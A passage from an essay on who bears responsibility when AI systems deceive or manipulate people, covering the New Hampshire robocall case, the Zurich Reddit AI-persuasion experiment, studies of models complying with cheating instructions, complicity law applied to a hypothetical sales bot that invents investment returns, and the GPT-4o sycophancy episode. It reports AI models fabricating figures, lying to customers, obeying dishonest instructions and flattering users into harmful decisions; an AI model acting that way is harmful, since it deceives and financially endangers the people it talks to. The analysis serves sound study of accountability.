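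The civil suit came closer to addressing Kramer's responsibility for the call. The League of Women Voters and three individual voters sued him and the three telephone companies, but not Carpenter or ElevenLabs. Kramer never answered the complaint. Lingo settled in March 2025, and Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation agreed to a consent judgment in which, according to the League of Women Voters, they acknowledged that the call could have intimidated voters.

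On 17 October 2025, a magistrate judge recommended judgment against Kramer on every count (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, *Report and Recommendation*, 2025). He had not made the calls himself, but she held him liable for the acts of the companies that made them as his agents. This is ordinary agency law, under which the agents can also be liable, unlike in innocent agency. His acquittal did not prevent this result because the civil claims rested on other statutes and required less proof.

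The three voters had all recognised the call as fake, and all voted. The court still awarded them money because the statutes set a sum for each violation, whether or not the deception works. Each voter was due $2,500, which the magistrate judge recommended tripling to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly. The Laconia Daily Sun reported that the district judge accepted her recommendation. His order of 21 November brought the total to $22,500. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Kramer said he would pay neither that nor the FCC's fine.

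Kramer's case is a weaker precedent than it looks because he never appeared to defend himself. A defendant who fails to appear concedes the alleged facts, so nobody argued against the reasoning. The fine is also uncertain. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026) reports that on 4 June 2026, in a case about two telephone carriers, the Court treated FCC orders imposing fines as statements of the agency's view that do not settle a dispute and that carriers need not pay at once. If the same reasoning covers an individual, the government will have to win in court before it can make Kramer pay. There are no reports that Kramer, who planned everything, has paid any of the fine, though a carrier that failed to check a number agreed to pay $1 million.

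### Researchers as commissioners

Unlike Kramer, Dana did not dictate the words, and neither did the University of Zurich researchers who ran AI-controlled accounts on r/changemyview from November 2024 to March 2025. On this Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, and neither the moderators nor the users knew that a machine had written them. Some accounts claimed an identity that made the argument more persuasive, such as a male rape victim, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. In one version of the experiment, the researchers first used another model to guess each person's age, gender and politics from their old posts. Their draft paper reported success rates three to six times as high as those of human commenters.

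The researchers told the moderators afterwards, and the moderators made it public in April 2025. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment morally and legally wrong and announced legal demands.

The researchers, like Dana, had set a goal and left the wording to the models. But they also said that a member of the team had reviewed every comment before it was posted, which makes them responsible for the false identities. Someone who knowingly sends a lie that someone else wrote seems no less responsible for it than if they had written it themselves.

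Their motives were better than Kramer's, and nobody is known to have lost money. They mostly caused what El-Sayed and colleagues call process harm. Invented life stories won people's trust and sometimes changed their minds. They were blamed and warned for this. Ruth could show the same harm and also a loss of $100,000.

### Stating a goal and leaving out the means

Most people who commission persuasion will state the result they want and let the system work, without writing a script or reviewing every message. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested how this kind of delegation affects honesty.

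Participants watched ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for each spot they reported, so reporting a two as a six gained them four cents. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reporting to a machine in one of three ways. The second study, with 801 people, let those in the machine groups choose whether to delegate, and about half did. The results for those who delegated were nearly the same as in the first study.

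| How people made the reports | What they had to do | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| By themselves | Report each roll | About 95% |
| Machine with explicit rules | State which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Machine trained on examples | Choose an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest data set | About 50% |
| Machine with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

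Köbis and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to cheat when they don't have to spell the cheating out. This fits the pattern, though the feelings participants reported afterwards did not clearly support it. The last row is uncomfortable for anyone judging commissioning users, because most of the people in it would probably have reported honestly if they had made the reports themselves, as nearly everyone in the first row did.

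Dana's instruction differs somewhat from the dial, however. Chance fixed the rolls, so the machine could raise the profit only by misreporting them, and anyone who thought briefly about "maximize profit" could see that. A sales assistant can succeed honestly, and a user who asks it for a sale may want exactly that. The experiment shows that people who want dishonest help can use a vague goal to hide that they want it, but it can't show that Dana was one of them.

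Ordinary written instructions produced less cheating than the dial. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for a human or a machine to report the rolls for them. They described about a quarter of the instructions as asking for some cheating, while independent readers put the figure at 40 percent. Dana's account of what she meant may similarly understate what she asked for, so a court should read what she typed.

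That study found no clear sign that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans, and a later study about declaring income for tax found a small difference. Humans and machines differed more in how often they complied. Human helpers carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. The four AI models complied with roughly 60 percent in the tax study and 95 percent in the die-roll study. Adding a flat ban on the specific lie to the end of the user's instruction reduced the models' compliance more than a general reminder about honesty did.

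These models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2023 and 2024, and their exact rates are a poor guide to newer ones. The customer-service experiment described earlier is a better guide, and some recent models in it hardly ever lied unless instructed to. But the behavior of the human helpers suggests a change that affects commissioners in general. A promoter who gave a salesman a questionable order used to run a fair risk that he would refuse, or at least ask what she meant. If software takes his place and doesn't object, she loses a check on her own conduct that she never had to arrange. She should set up another check, and an easy start would be one sentence telling the assistant to quote no returns except those in an attached document.

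Responsibility also depends on how the person chose the assistant. In a supplementary study by the same team, participants could pick a human or machine helper after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest helpers of both kinds, and chose a fully dishonest machine more readily than a fully dishonest person. If Dana had picked Pitchline because its assistant closed a suspicious number of sales, it would be a weak excuse that she hadn't chosen its methods.

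Under the American doctrine of *willful blindness*, a person who deliberately avoids learning a fact can be treated as if they knew it. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a company copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying, and the lawyer found none. The US Supreme Court treated the company as if it had known about the patent, because the company believed there was a high probability that one existed and took deliberate steps to avoid finding out. The doctrine requires both the belief and the deliberate steps. A user who has seen the assistant invent figures for other customers, and stops reading the chat logs for that reason, is therefore close to having told any later lie herself, while one who never opens the logs because she is busy is careless at most.

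### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules on how their models should treat instructions. These rules don't bind a court, and a company can't cancel its duties to Ruth by publishing them, but they show what a user could reasonably expect.

In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks them to hold conduct that nobody requested to a higher standard than conduct that a user or business requested. Similarly, a broker who moves a client's savings into a terrible fund on her own initiative is more to blame than one who does it on the client's orders. Anthropic also wants Claude to be honest with people it isn't working for, such as the other side in a negotiation. By these principles, the assistant should not have lied to Ruth even if Dana had asked it to, and lying without being asked was worse.

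OpenAI reorganised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. Faithfulness to human intent is now its foundation, with honesty and transparency as a separate value. Under it, models should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people value, within limits that OpenAI sets, and use judgement on anything the instructions don't cover. Dana's instructions named only a customer and a result, so the assistant used its own judgement in everything it said to Ruth.

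Both approaches favour Dana somewhat. If developers tell the public that their models are honest even when users don't ask them to be, users have some reason to rely on that, and it is harder to call Dana careless for not forbidding lies. This helps her only if the model she used came with such a promise and she had seen nothing to make her doubt it.

The position reverses when users lie to the system. Under Anthropic's constitution, false context can shift responsibility for the harm onto the person who supplied it. OpenAI's first Model Spec, published in May 2024, gave the example of a user who says he runs a shop and asks how shoplifters work. If he is really a thief, OpenAI counted the answer as misuse by him, not as a fault in the model. In a real case, the Zurich researchers told the model in one of their prompts that the Reddit users had given informed consent and that it need not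 worry about ethics or privacy. None of the users had consented. Whether or not the model should have accepted that claim, the people who wrote it can't blame the model for doing so.

If Dana had typed in the false returns herself, the assistant would have repeated her lie to Ruth, much as the nurse in *Michael* was meant to pass on the poison. The doctrine of innocent agency would then apply easily.

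### Dana's share

Suppose that Dana believed in the scheme, gave no instruction except to persuade Ruth, and never read the conversation. She did not commit fraud, but she was careless. She was selling an investment, and past returns are the first thing that customers ask about and that dishonest sellers exaggerate. She had only one customer and one conversation to read, and she stood to gain if it went well. Checking would have taken a few minutes, and someone else's $100,000 was at risk.

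That makes Dana seriously to blame, and much more so than Ruth, who had no way of knowing that the figures were made up. It doesn't obviously make Dana more to blame than the two companies. Modelco had test results showing that its model tended to make up figures, and Dana had none. Dana is first in line, so her conduct is the natural place to start, but it would be a mistake to stop there just because she is easy to find.

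If she read the messages before Ruth paid and recognised the returns as false, she was not merely careless. She could have warned Ruth with a short message and didn't, so she should answer for the lie as if she had written it, like the researchers who approved each comment. The chat log will often show what she saw, so in this respect a dishonest person takes a greater risk by delegating to a machine than by speaking privately to a salesman.

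The worst version is if Dana knew that the scheme was worthless, because she then wanted Ruth to hand over money that Ruth would never get back. It matters very little which lie persuaded Ruth, just as it mattered little in *Michael* that the mother had not planned for the nurse's son to give the poison.

This reasoning is easier to apply to one customer than to thousands. A promoter who sends the assistant to 9,000 people can't read every conversation, but she could test it on a few dozen customers first, restrict it to figures she had checked, or read a sample each day. If she does none of these things, being unable to read everything is a poor excuse, because she chose how many people to approach.

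## Are the deployer and the developer accomplices?

Suppose Dana did know the scheme was worthless. In that case, she defrauded Ruth using Pitchline's assistant and Modelco's model. Neither company had heard of Ruth or wanted her cheated. But the assistant wrote every message that persuaded Ruth to pay, which raises the question of whether the companies behind it were Dana's accomplices.

### What an accomplice does

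In complicity, a *principal* commits a wrong and an *accomplice* contributes to it, for example by lending a burglar a ladder. Lending a ladder is normally harmless, so the lender's responsibility depends heavily on his state of mind. He might *know* that the borrower plans a burglary and not care, or he might have the *purpose* of helping it succeed, perhaps because he will get a share of the stolen goods. If he takes part in the burglary itself, he becomes a second principal.

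An accomplice's responsibility depends on the principal's. If someone borrows a ladder to commit a burglary but changes his mind, the lender is not complicit in a burglary, even if he hoped for one, because none took place.

Legal theorists disagree about whether accomplices make a causal difference to the crime. Sanford Kadish, in "Complicity, Cause and Blame" (1985), accepted Hart and Honoré's view that people do not normally cause each other's free choices. On that view, someone who lends a burglar a ladder does not cause the burglary, so the law needs a separate doctrine of complicity to hold the lender liable. Kadish thought this doctrine covered both influencing the principal's decision and helping him carry it out. John Gardner argued in "Complicity and Causality" (2007) that accomplices do make a causal difference, as principals do, but make it through the principals. In the burglary,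 the lender makes a difference to the owner's loss by making a difference to what the burglar does.

The Alabama case *State v. Tally* (1894) tests both views. Judge Tally knew that his wife's brothers had set off to kill a man named Ross, and that a relative of Ross had sent a telegram to warn him. Tally telegraphed the operator not to deliver the warning. The operator complied, and the brothers killed Ross without knowing that Tally had helped them. Ross might have died even if he had read the warning. The Alabama Supreme Court held that this was no defence, because help counts if it makes a crime easier, even if the crime would have happened without it. The ruling fits Kadish's view, which requires only that Tally assisted. Gardner has to explain what difference Tally made, and the best answer is probably that he took away Ross's chance to hide.

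Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that someone can be an accomplice without making any difference to the outcome. He gives the example of the 1945 bombing of Dresden, where so many crews took part that the city would have burned even if any one of them had been absent. Each airman still intentionally did his part in burning it. In Kutz's view, anyone who intentionally joins a shared project is answerable for what the group does.

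Pitchline fares differently under these theories. Its assistant wrote the whole pitch, so Kadish and Gardner would easily find a contribution and would then ask about the company's state of mind. Kutz would ask what Pitchline had joined. It took part in selling things by chatbot, which is lawful, and didn't know that Dana was running a fraud. But if a Pitchline engineer had guessed what Dana was doing and fixed a bug for her because he wanted the fraud to work, he would be complicit on Kutz's view, even if the bug had no effect on her conversation with Ruth.

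### Knowing and wanting

Courts have also disagreed about whether an accomplice must want the wrong to happen. In *United States v. Peoni* (1938), Judge Learned Hand wrote that an accomplice must take part in the wrong "as in something that he wishes to bring about". Peoni had sold counterfeit banknotes to one man, who sold them to another. The court held that Peoni was not an accomplice to the second buyer's possession of them. The decision makes it harder to argue that Modelco is an accomplice, because Modelco supplied Pitchline, which then supplied Dana.

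English judges have required less. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1959), Patrick Devlin wrote that a man who sells a gun for use in a murder can be an accomplice even if he is interested only in the money.

Devlin's seller is also complicit under the moral theory that the physician Chiara Lepora and the philosopher Robert Goodin set out in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They argue that knowingly contributing to someone else's wrongdoing is enough for complicity, even if the contributor doesn't share the wrongdoer's aims or act jointly with him. This seems right as an account of blame, because having nothing against the victim does little to excuse a seller who knew what the gun was for.

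### Scoring Pitchline and Modelco

The same book offers a way to grade complicity. Lepora and Goodin make an accomplice's blame depend on how bad the principal's wrong was, how far the accomplice is morally responsible for contributing to it, how much he contributed, and how far he shared the principal's purpose. An online summary of their framework, *What is complicity?*, writes this as an equation:

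CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

CB is the blame for complicity, RF is the responsibility factor, BF is the badness of the principal's wrong, CF is the contribution, and SP is the shared purpose.

The scores below are invented and only illustrate how the equation works. Each factor runs from 0 to 1, so the highest possible total is 2. All three columns assume that Dana was a deliberate fraudster. The middle column also assumes that Pitchline kept serving her after three earlier customers had complained to it about her.

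| Factor | Pitchline, no complaints | Pitchline, after complaints | Modelco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badness of the fraud (BF) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Responsibility for contributing (RF) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Contribution (CF) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Shared purpose (SP) | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Blame for complicity (CB) | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.05 |

Badness is the same throughout because there is only one fraud. It gets 0.6 because taking a 71-year-old's savings is serious but not murder.

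Responsibility is low for both companies in the first and last columns because neither knew that Dana was dishonest. The 0.2 reflects what each might have suspected about customers who use sales bots. If responsibility requires actual knowledge, that value becomes 0, and so does the blame.

Contribution depends partly on how close each party was to the harm. Pitchline's service spoke to Ruth directly, while Modelco was one step further removed. The summary also includes reversibility as a factor, but this hardly distinguishes the two companies, because Pitchline could have suspended Dana at any time before Ruth paid, and Modelco, if it hosted the model, could have suspended Pitchline.

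Shared purpose is hard to score. If Pitchline had earned a commission on each sale, it would have wanted Ruth to pay, as Dana did. But it would have gained just as much from an honest sale, so the fraud would not have been its purpose. The summary describes a range of attitudes to a wrongdoer's plan, from eagerly adopting it to merely complying. After the complaints arrived, Pitchline was close to complying, so it scores 0.1.

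For Pitchline after the complaints, the sum is (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8) + (0.9 × 0.1), or 0.522. Pitchline's blame rises more than fivefold, although the assistant did the same thing in both versions. Most of the rise comes from the responsibility factor, which multiplies both terms of the sum. An investigator with limited time should therefore look at Pitchline's complaints inbox before its marketing.

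Badness appears only in the first half of the equation, so fully sharing the purpose of a prank adds as much blame as fully sharing the purpose of a murder. To avoid this, anyone using the equation would have to include the badness of the aim in the shared-purpose score.

Modelco's 0.05 measures only its part in *Dana's* fraud. Modelco would also be at fault for supplying the model despite its own test results, even if every customer were honest. A formula for complicity can't account for that fault.

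### When nobody is guilty of fraud

If Dana believed in the scheme and never read the conversation, neither she nor the assistant is guilty of fraud, so the companies have no fraudster to be accomplices to. The doctrine of innocent agency doesn't make the companies guilty either, because neither meant Ruth to be deceived.

Dana's carelessness might serve as the principal wrong instead. People can knowingly help others to be careless, like a passenger who urges a drunk driver to go faster. Pitchline may have known that Dana was being careless, since its records would show whether she had ever opened the chat. Still, it would be strange to treat Pitchline as an accomplice to Dana's failure to read her messages when it was more plainly at fault for switching off the warning.

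Pitchline itself may also have committed a fraud of its own if it had seen the test results and knowingly let the assistant quote invented returns, and Modelco could be an accomplice to that fraud. Ruth's claim against Modelco would then somewhat resemble the one against Google in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which alleges that Google supplied another company with the underlying technology while knowing the risks.

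If neither of these fits, complicity is the wrong doctrine, though this may matter less than it seems. Kadish thought the law needed complicity because a free person stands between the accomplice and the harm. In the honest version of the case, the lie came from a machine instead, so Ruth can try to connect the companies' conduct to her loss directly, as she could if a badly made heater had burned down her house. She would have to show that Pitchline or Modelco was negligent, or that the product was defective under rules that a later section covers. If Modelco had tested its model properly and found no problems, and Pitchline had left its warning on, she might well fail and bear the loss herself.

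Strangely, a careless company could be better off with a dishonest customer. Pitchline could argue that Dana's deliberate fraud was an intervening act that cut off its liability for negligence, and also that it knew too little to be her accomplice. Courts can avoid this result by holding, as one did with the decorator in *Stansbie v Troman*, that a party who carelessly creates a risk of crime can't use the crime as an excuse. If Pitchline should have had swindlers in mind when it set up its safeguards, Dana's fraud should not relieve it of that liability.

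### Knowing and substantial assistance

American civil law calls complicity *aiding and abetting*. The leading case is *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983). Linda Hamilton lived for five years with a burglar, Bernard Welch, and did the typing and bookkeeping for his sales of stolen goods. When a doctor named Michael Halberstam came home during one of Welch's burglaries, Welch shot him dead. Hamilton was not there, but a federal appeals court in Washington held her liable for the death because she had knowingly helped Welch's business and violence is a foreseeable part of burglary.

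The U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) sets out what *Halberstam* requires. The person whom the defendant helped must have committed a wrongful act that caused an injury. The defendant must have been generally aware of playing a role in something illegal or wrongful, and must have "knowingly and substantially" assisted the wrong itself. To decide whether help was substantial, courts look at the kind of wrong, the amount of help, whether the defendant was present, the defendant's relationship with the wrongdoer, the defendant's state of mind, and how long the help lasted.

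In *Twitter*, the family of Nawras Alassaf sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a statute that makes people who aid terrorists liable. Alassaf was one of 39 people whom a gunman killed at an Istanbul nightclub in 2017 on behalf of ISIS. The companies allegedly knew that ISIS used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and their algorithms recommended ISIS material to users likely to be interested in it. The Court accepted that this met the first two requirements but unanimously rejected the claim on the third. The family had not alleged that ISIS planned the attack on the platforms or that the companies gave ISIS special treatment. They mainly complained that the companies had done too little to remove ISIS from the platforms.

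The Court also explained that weaker evidence of knowledge requires stronger evidence of assistance, and vice versa. This gives Ruth a better argument than Alassaf's family had, because Pitchline's assistance was extensive. Its service chose the arguments, wrote the messages and was, in a sense, present throughout. If Pitchline had some reason to suspect Dana in particular, a court might not need much more. Without such a reason, the court would probably not find that Pitchline was even generally aware that it was helping a fraud.

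### Gun makers and a mail-order pharmacy

The Court returned to the subject in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico had sued seven American gun manufacturers over weapons that reached its drug cartels. The guns passed from manufacturers to distributors to dealers, and a small minority of dealers made most of the sales to traffickers. Mexico argued that the manufacturers knew who these dealers were, kept supplying them and refused to impose simple controls, such as a ban on bulk sales.

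The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Mexico. Justice Elena Kagan had little doubt that some dealers sold guns illegally and that the manufacturers knew it. But the manufacturers sold to distributors, not directly to dealers, and Mexico had not named the rogue dealers or explained how the manufacturers would have identified them. Mexico's remaining allegations amounted to indifference, which does not count as assistance. Kagan added that failing to supervise independent retailers rarely makes a supplier an accomplice.

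She contrasted the manufacturers with a mail-order pharmacy in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943). A typical doctor bought at most 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. The pharmacy sold one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a *month*, or 300 to 360 times as much morphine. It gave him special discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, although the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it. The Court upheld the pharmacy's conviction.

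Pitchline looks more like the gun manufacturers if it merely sold Dana the standard service. It would look more like the pharmacy if it had received complaints about her, offered her a discount for contacting more pensioners and sent her tips on closing sales faster. Switching off the warning falls somewhere between the two. If Pitchline did this for every customer, Dana got no special treatment. But Ruth has some basis for a case if Pitchline did it at Dana's request, knowing that the warning told people to check figures.

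Aiding and abetting usually requires an act rather than an omission. Switching off a warning is an act, while never having had one is an omission, even though the customer sees the same screen either way. According to the law firm Freshfields' *What exactly is aiding and abetting anyway*, lower courts have applied *Twitter* differently depending on whether a plaintiff alleges active misconduct or passive failure. Lawyers thinking only about complicity might therefore advise Pitchline not to offer safeguards that it could later be held liable for removing. Negligence law gives better incentives, because it can also hold a company liable for never having taken a reasonable precaution.

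### What *Cox v. Sony* changed

On 25 March 2026 the Court further narrowed one kind of secondary liability. Sony and other music companies had sued Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, over songs that its customers shared illegally. Over about two years, a firm working for the music companies sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying connections linked to illegal sharing. In that period Cox cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 percent of the infringement identified in the notices. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

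In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), all nine justices sided with Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven of them that a provider is liable for a customer's infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or sold a service with no other substantial use. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, by the law professor Ochoa (2026), notes that the opinion seems to reject the older standard, under which a provider was liable if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it.

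If courts applied the same rule to fraud, Pitchline could escape liability even if Dana had told it exactly what she was planning, because it hadn't encouraged her and its assistant has plenty of legitimate uses. In *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement*, Mann can imagine the decision affecting disputes over AI systems that go wrong in ways nobody designed.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have applied ordinary aiding-and-abetting law. In her view, courts can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. Someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot somebody, can be liable for the shooting even without wanting it. Cox lacked such knowledge because the notices identified only an internet connection, which a whole household or university might share. Pitchline would find it harder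 to make this argument, since it knows which account ran each conversation and may have the full text.

None of these rulings settles Ruth's case. *Twitter* interprets a terrorism statute and *Cox* interprets copyright law, but Ruth would probably sue under her state's law of fraud and negligence, where courts may follow these rulings but don't have to. The limit on *Smith & Wesson* is even more important, because a federal statute bars most lawsuits against gun manufacturers over what criminals do with their guns. Mexico mainly complained that the manufacturers had not taken reasonable care, but it had to allege that they had aided and abetted a crime to get around the statute. No comparable law specifically protects companies that make sales chatbots, so Ruth can lose the argument about complicity and still argue that Pitchline and Modelco were careless.

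### "It's a general-purpose tool"

Both companies could reply that they sell a tool and that customers decide how to use it. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Twitter*, comparing social media platforms to email and mobile phones. Few people would call a phone company an accomplice to every phone fraud, and the world would be worse if phone companies had to listen to calls to avoid becoming accomplices.

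But a phone company doesn't write what the caller says. The Court described the recommendation algorithms as indifferent to the content they passed on, whereas the assistant made up the content. The comparison also works better for Modelco, whose model can write code and translate letters, than for Pitchline, which sells a tool for persuading people to buy things.

Even so, persuading people to buy things is lawful, and most of Pitchline's customers may do it honestly. In *Smith & Wesson*, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to treat gun manufacturers as accomplices for making rifles that cartels liked, because many ordinary people bought them too. Pitchline can therefore answer the charge that it was complicit in Dana's fraud by showing that its tool is general-purpose, unless it knew about her. That defence doesn't address the charge that the tool itself was badly made, just as a car's many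 uses don't excuse its manufacturer from fitting working brakes.

### "Someone else would have done it"

Pitchline might also argue that Dana would have gone to a rival if it had turned her away. This argument deserves a serious answer because a refusal that protects nobody can look like a way to keep one's own conscience clear. The philosopher Bernard Williams described an unemployed chemist, George, who is offered a job in a weapons laboratory. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. George's refusal would leave his family poorer and might well speed up the research.

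Lepora and Goodin allow that contributing to a wrong, though itself wrong, can be the right thing to do if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. Henry Shue, in *Complicity and torture* (2017), is persuaded that people who contribute causally to a wrong can sometimes be right to do so. A doctor may be right to treat a torture victim even if the treatment keeps him alive for more torture.

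Pitchline still contributed to the harm, even if a substitute was available. A hired killer cannot defend himself by naming another killer who would have taken the job, and Tally could not defend himself by saying that Ross would have died anyway. At most, the existence of a substitute should lower Pitchline's score for contribution.

It also matters which supplier would have replaced Pitchline. In the customer-service experiment, some models were far more honest than others. If Dana had gone to a rival that used one of the more honest models, Ruth might never have heard about the invented returns. Pitchline would have to show that the next supplier would have been at least as bad.

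A supplier's excuse that the customer would have gone elsewhere also depends on other suppliers being willing to serve him. In her *Cox* opinion, Sotomayor imagines a customer who tells a shop that he needs a new internet connection because "the other, more scrupulous" provider cut him off for piracy. Under the majority's rule, the shop can sell him one. If the shop defends the sale by saying that he would have found a connection somewhere, it is relying on there being other shops like itself, and it has also undone the scrupulous provider's decision to cut him off.

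This defence would be strongest for companies that reduce the harm. A deployer that blocks unchecked figures and keeps its warnings on could argue that dishonest promoters do less damage with its assistant than they would with a rival's. Pitchline can't make that argument because it switched its warning off.

### "We only knew in general"

Any company with enough customers knows that some of them are criminals, but this general knowledge doesn't make it an accomplice to their crimes. A supermarket can be nearly certain that someone will use one of its kitchen knives in a stabbing this year, and we don't consider it complicit. If general knowledge were enough, almost everyone who sells anything useful would be complicit in some crime.

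Justice Thomas tested the limits of this at the *Twitter* hearing. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, he asked about lending a gun to a friend who was "a mugger, a murderer, and a burglar", without knowing or wanting to know what the friend would do with it. Twitter's lawyer, Seth Waxman, thought this would not be aiding and abetting. Many people will find that hard to accept. Unlike the supermarket, the lender knows he is dealing with a violent criminal, even though he knows nothing about the particular crime. This suggests that knowing what someone is like can matter as much as knowing what they plan to do.

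Pitchline runs the conversations, so it could learn about particular people more easily than Cox or the gun manufacturers could. But it doesn't know something just because it could find out, and customers have good reasons not to want companies reading all their chats. Once Pitchline has specific complaints about Dana, it can't claim to have had only general knowledge. If it then avoids looking at her account so that it won't learn more, a court may treat it as if it had looked, under the doctrine of willful blindness.

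General knowledge of a risk is best used to justify general precautions. A supermarket can do little to make kitchen knives safe in a murderer's hands, but Pitchline could stop its assistant from quoting any return that a customer hadn't documented. This would protect Ruth whether Dana was dishonest, foolish, or honest but unlucky with her software. So a defence that works well against a charge of complicity can help to prove negligence, because a company that says it always knew about the risk has admitted that it could have planned for it.

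### Hilbert's layers of intention

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) proposes a way to assign responsibility to everyone in the chain without looking for a guilty principal. It argues that an AI system's output combines human intentions, because people make deliberate choices at every stage of building and using the system. It divides these choices into five layers.

| Layer | What people decide there | In Ruth's case |
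|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | What the system should optimise for | Modelco |
| 1. Training | Data, design and feedback | Modelco |
| 2. Deployment | Instructions, safeguards and audience | Pitchline |
| 3. Use | What to ask for | Dana |
| 4. Duty of care | Whether to watch for harm and correct it | Dana and Pitchline |

For each layer, Hilbert asks whether the conduct is attributable to the party, whether it caused a foreseeable harm, and what share of responsibility follows. The share grows with how specifically the party intended the output and how foreseeable the harm was. He compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The manufacturer chooses the die's shape, though not the result of any roll, and so is responsible for the kinds of results that the shape made foreseeable. If only a rare sequence of rolls is dangerous, a clear warning may shift responsibility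 to the person rolling.

This handles the honest version of Ruth's case much better than complicity does. Modelco built a model that it knew would sometimes invent returns, and Pitchline removed the warning, so both can be responsible even if Dana committed no crime. Hilbert also makes a good case that companies can control manipulation, because it is hard to blame the technology for how widely models differ on a child-safety benchmark he cites. Scores for resisting emotional grooming and manipulation ranged from 0 percent for Grok 4 to 90 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and OpenAI's later GPT-5.4 fell back to 77 percent.

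However, intention matters less to Hilbert's argument than the title suggests. He accepts that hardly anyone intends the harmful output itself, and holds people liable when their deliberate decisions made that *category* of output a foreseeable risk. But every product results from deliberate decisions, including the badly made heater. The careful manufacturer differs from the careless one in what each could foresee and prevent, which is close to the ordinary test for negligence.

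Grading by specificity also gives different answers depending on how one describes the output. If the output was "a message persuading Ruth to invest", Dana's intention was by far the most specific, since she named both the customer and the result. If it was "a made-up figure for past returns", Dana hadn't thought about it, while Modelco had seen its model produce such figures in tests. Hilbert asks under what description an act was intentional, but he gives no rule for choosing between descriptions, and here the choice decides who comes first. The second description seems better, because the invented figure made the pitch wrongful.

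Hilbert discloses that he has given expert testimony in ongoing litigation over social media algorithms and AI. He also overstates what courts have decided. For example, he writes that a court held a company liable for its hiring software in *Mobley v. Workday*, but the 2024 ruling only let a job applicant's claim go ahead. His account is more convincing as a description of who made which decision than as evidence that courts have agreed on a theory of liability.

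He acknowledges four gaps in the existing law: responsibility is hard to divide among many contributors, fault is hard to prove inside an opaque model, some harms appear only after release, and lawsuits are slow. For the problem of proof, he suggests presuming that a system was defective if it caused a foreseeable kind of harm, unless the company shows otherwise. This would help Ruth a lot, because she has no access to Modelco's training data and may not know that its tests exist. Modelco would have to show that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, despite having those test results in its files.

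## Who answers for persuasion that nobody asked for?

Dana wanted Ruth to be persuaded, but often no user wants anyone to be persuaded. Suppose Ruth had found the scheme herself and mentioned it to a general-purpose chatbot, which Pitchline ran on Modelco's model, wanting only an opinion. The chatbot called it a bold and intelligent plan, so she put in her $100,000 and lost it. Nobody at either company had asked the chatbot to praise bad investments. The same problem arises, with much worse consequences, in the lawsuits over people who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT.

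### The argument for a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the problem its name in "The responsibility gap" (2004). He was writing about machines that learn, and his argument goes roughly like this:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it.
2. To control a machine, they must be able to predict how it will behave.
3. A learning machine gets its behaviour from data and experience, not from rules that someone wrote, so neither its makers nor its operators can predict what it will do.
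4. They therefore lack control, and it would be unjust to blame them.
5. The machine can't deserve blame either, so nobody is responsible.

Matthias thought society could either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

The argument's weak point is the word "predict". Nobody at Modelco could have predicted the sentence that the chatbot would write to Ruth, but blame rarely requires such a precise prediction. A man who lets an aggressive dog loose near a playground can't say which child it will bite, but we blame him because he could foresee that it might bite one. Hilbert makes the same point with the comparison to a many-sided die. The makers' blame depends on whether they could foresee that *kind* of behaviour, which varies with the behaviour and the date.

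### What OpenAI could foresee about flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they told it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and published two posts explaining what had happened, "Sycophancy in GPT-4o" and "Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy". It admitted that, besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

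OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to score higher. For this update, it added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed the new score had weakened the effect of its main one, which had been limiting the flattery.

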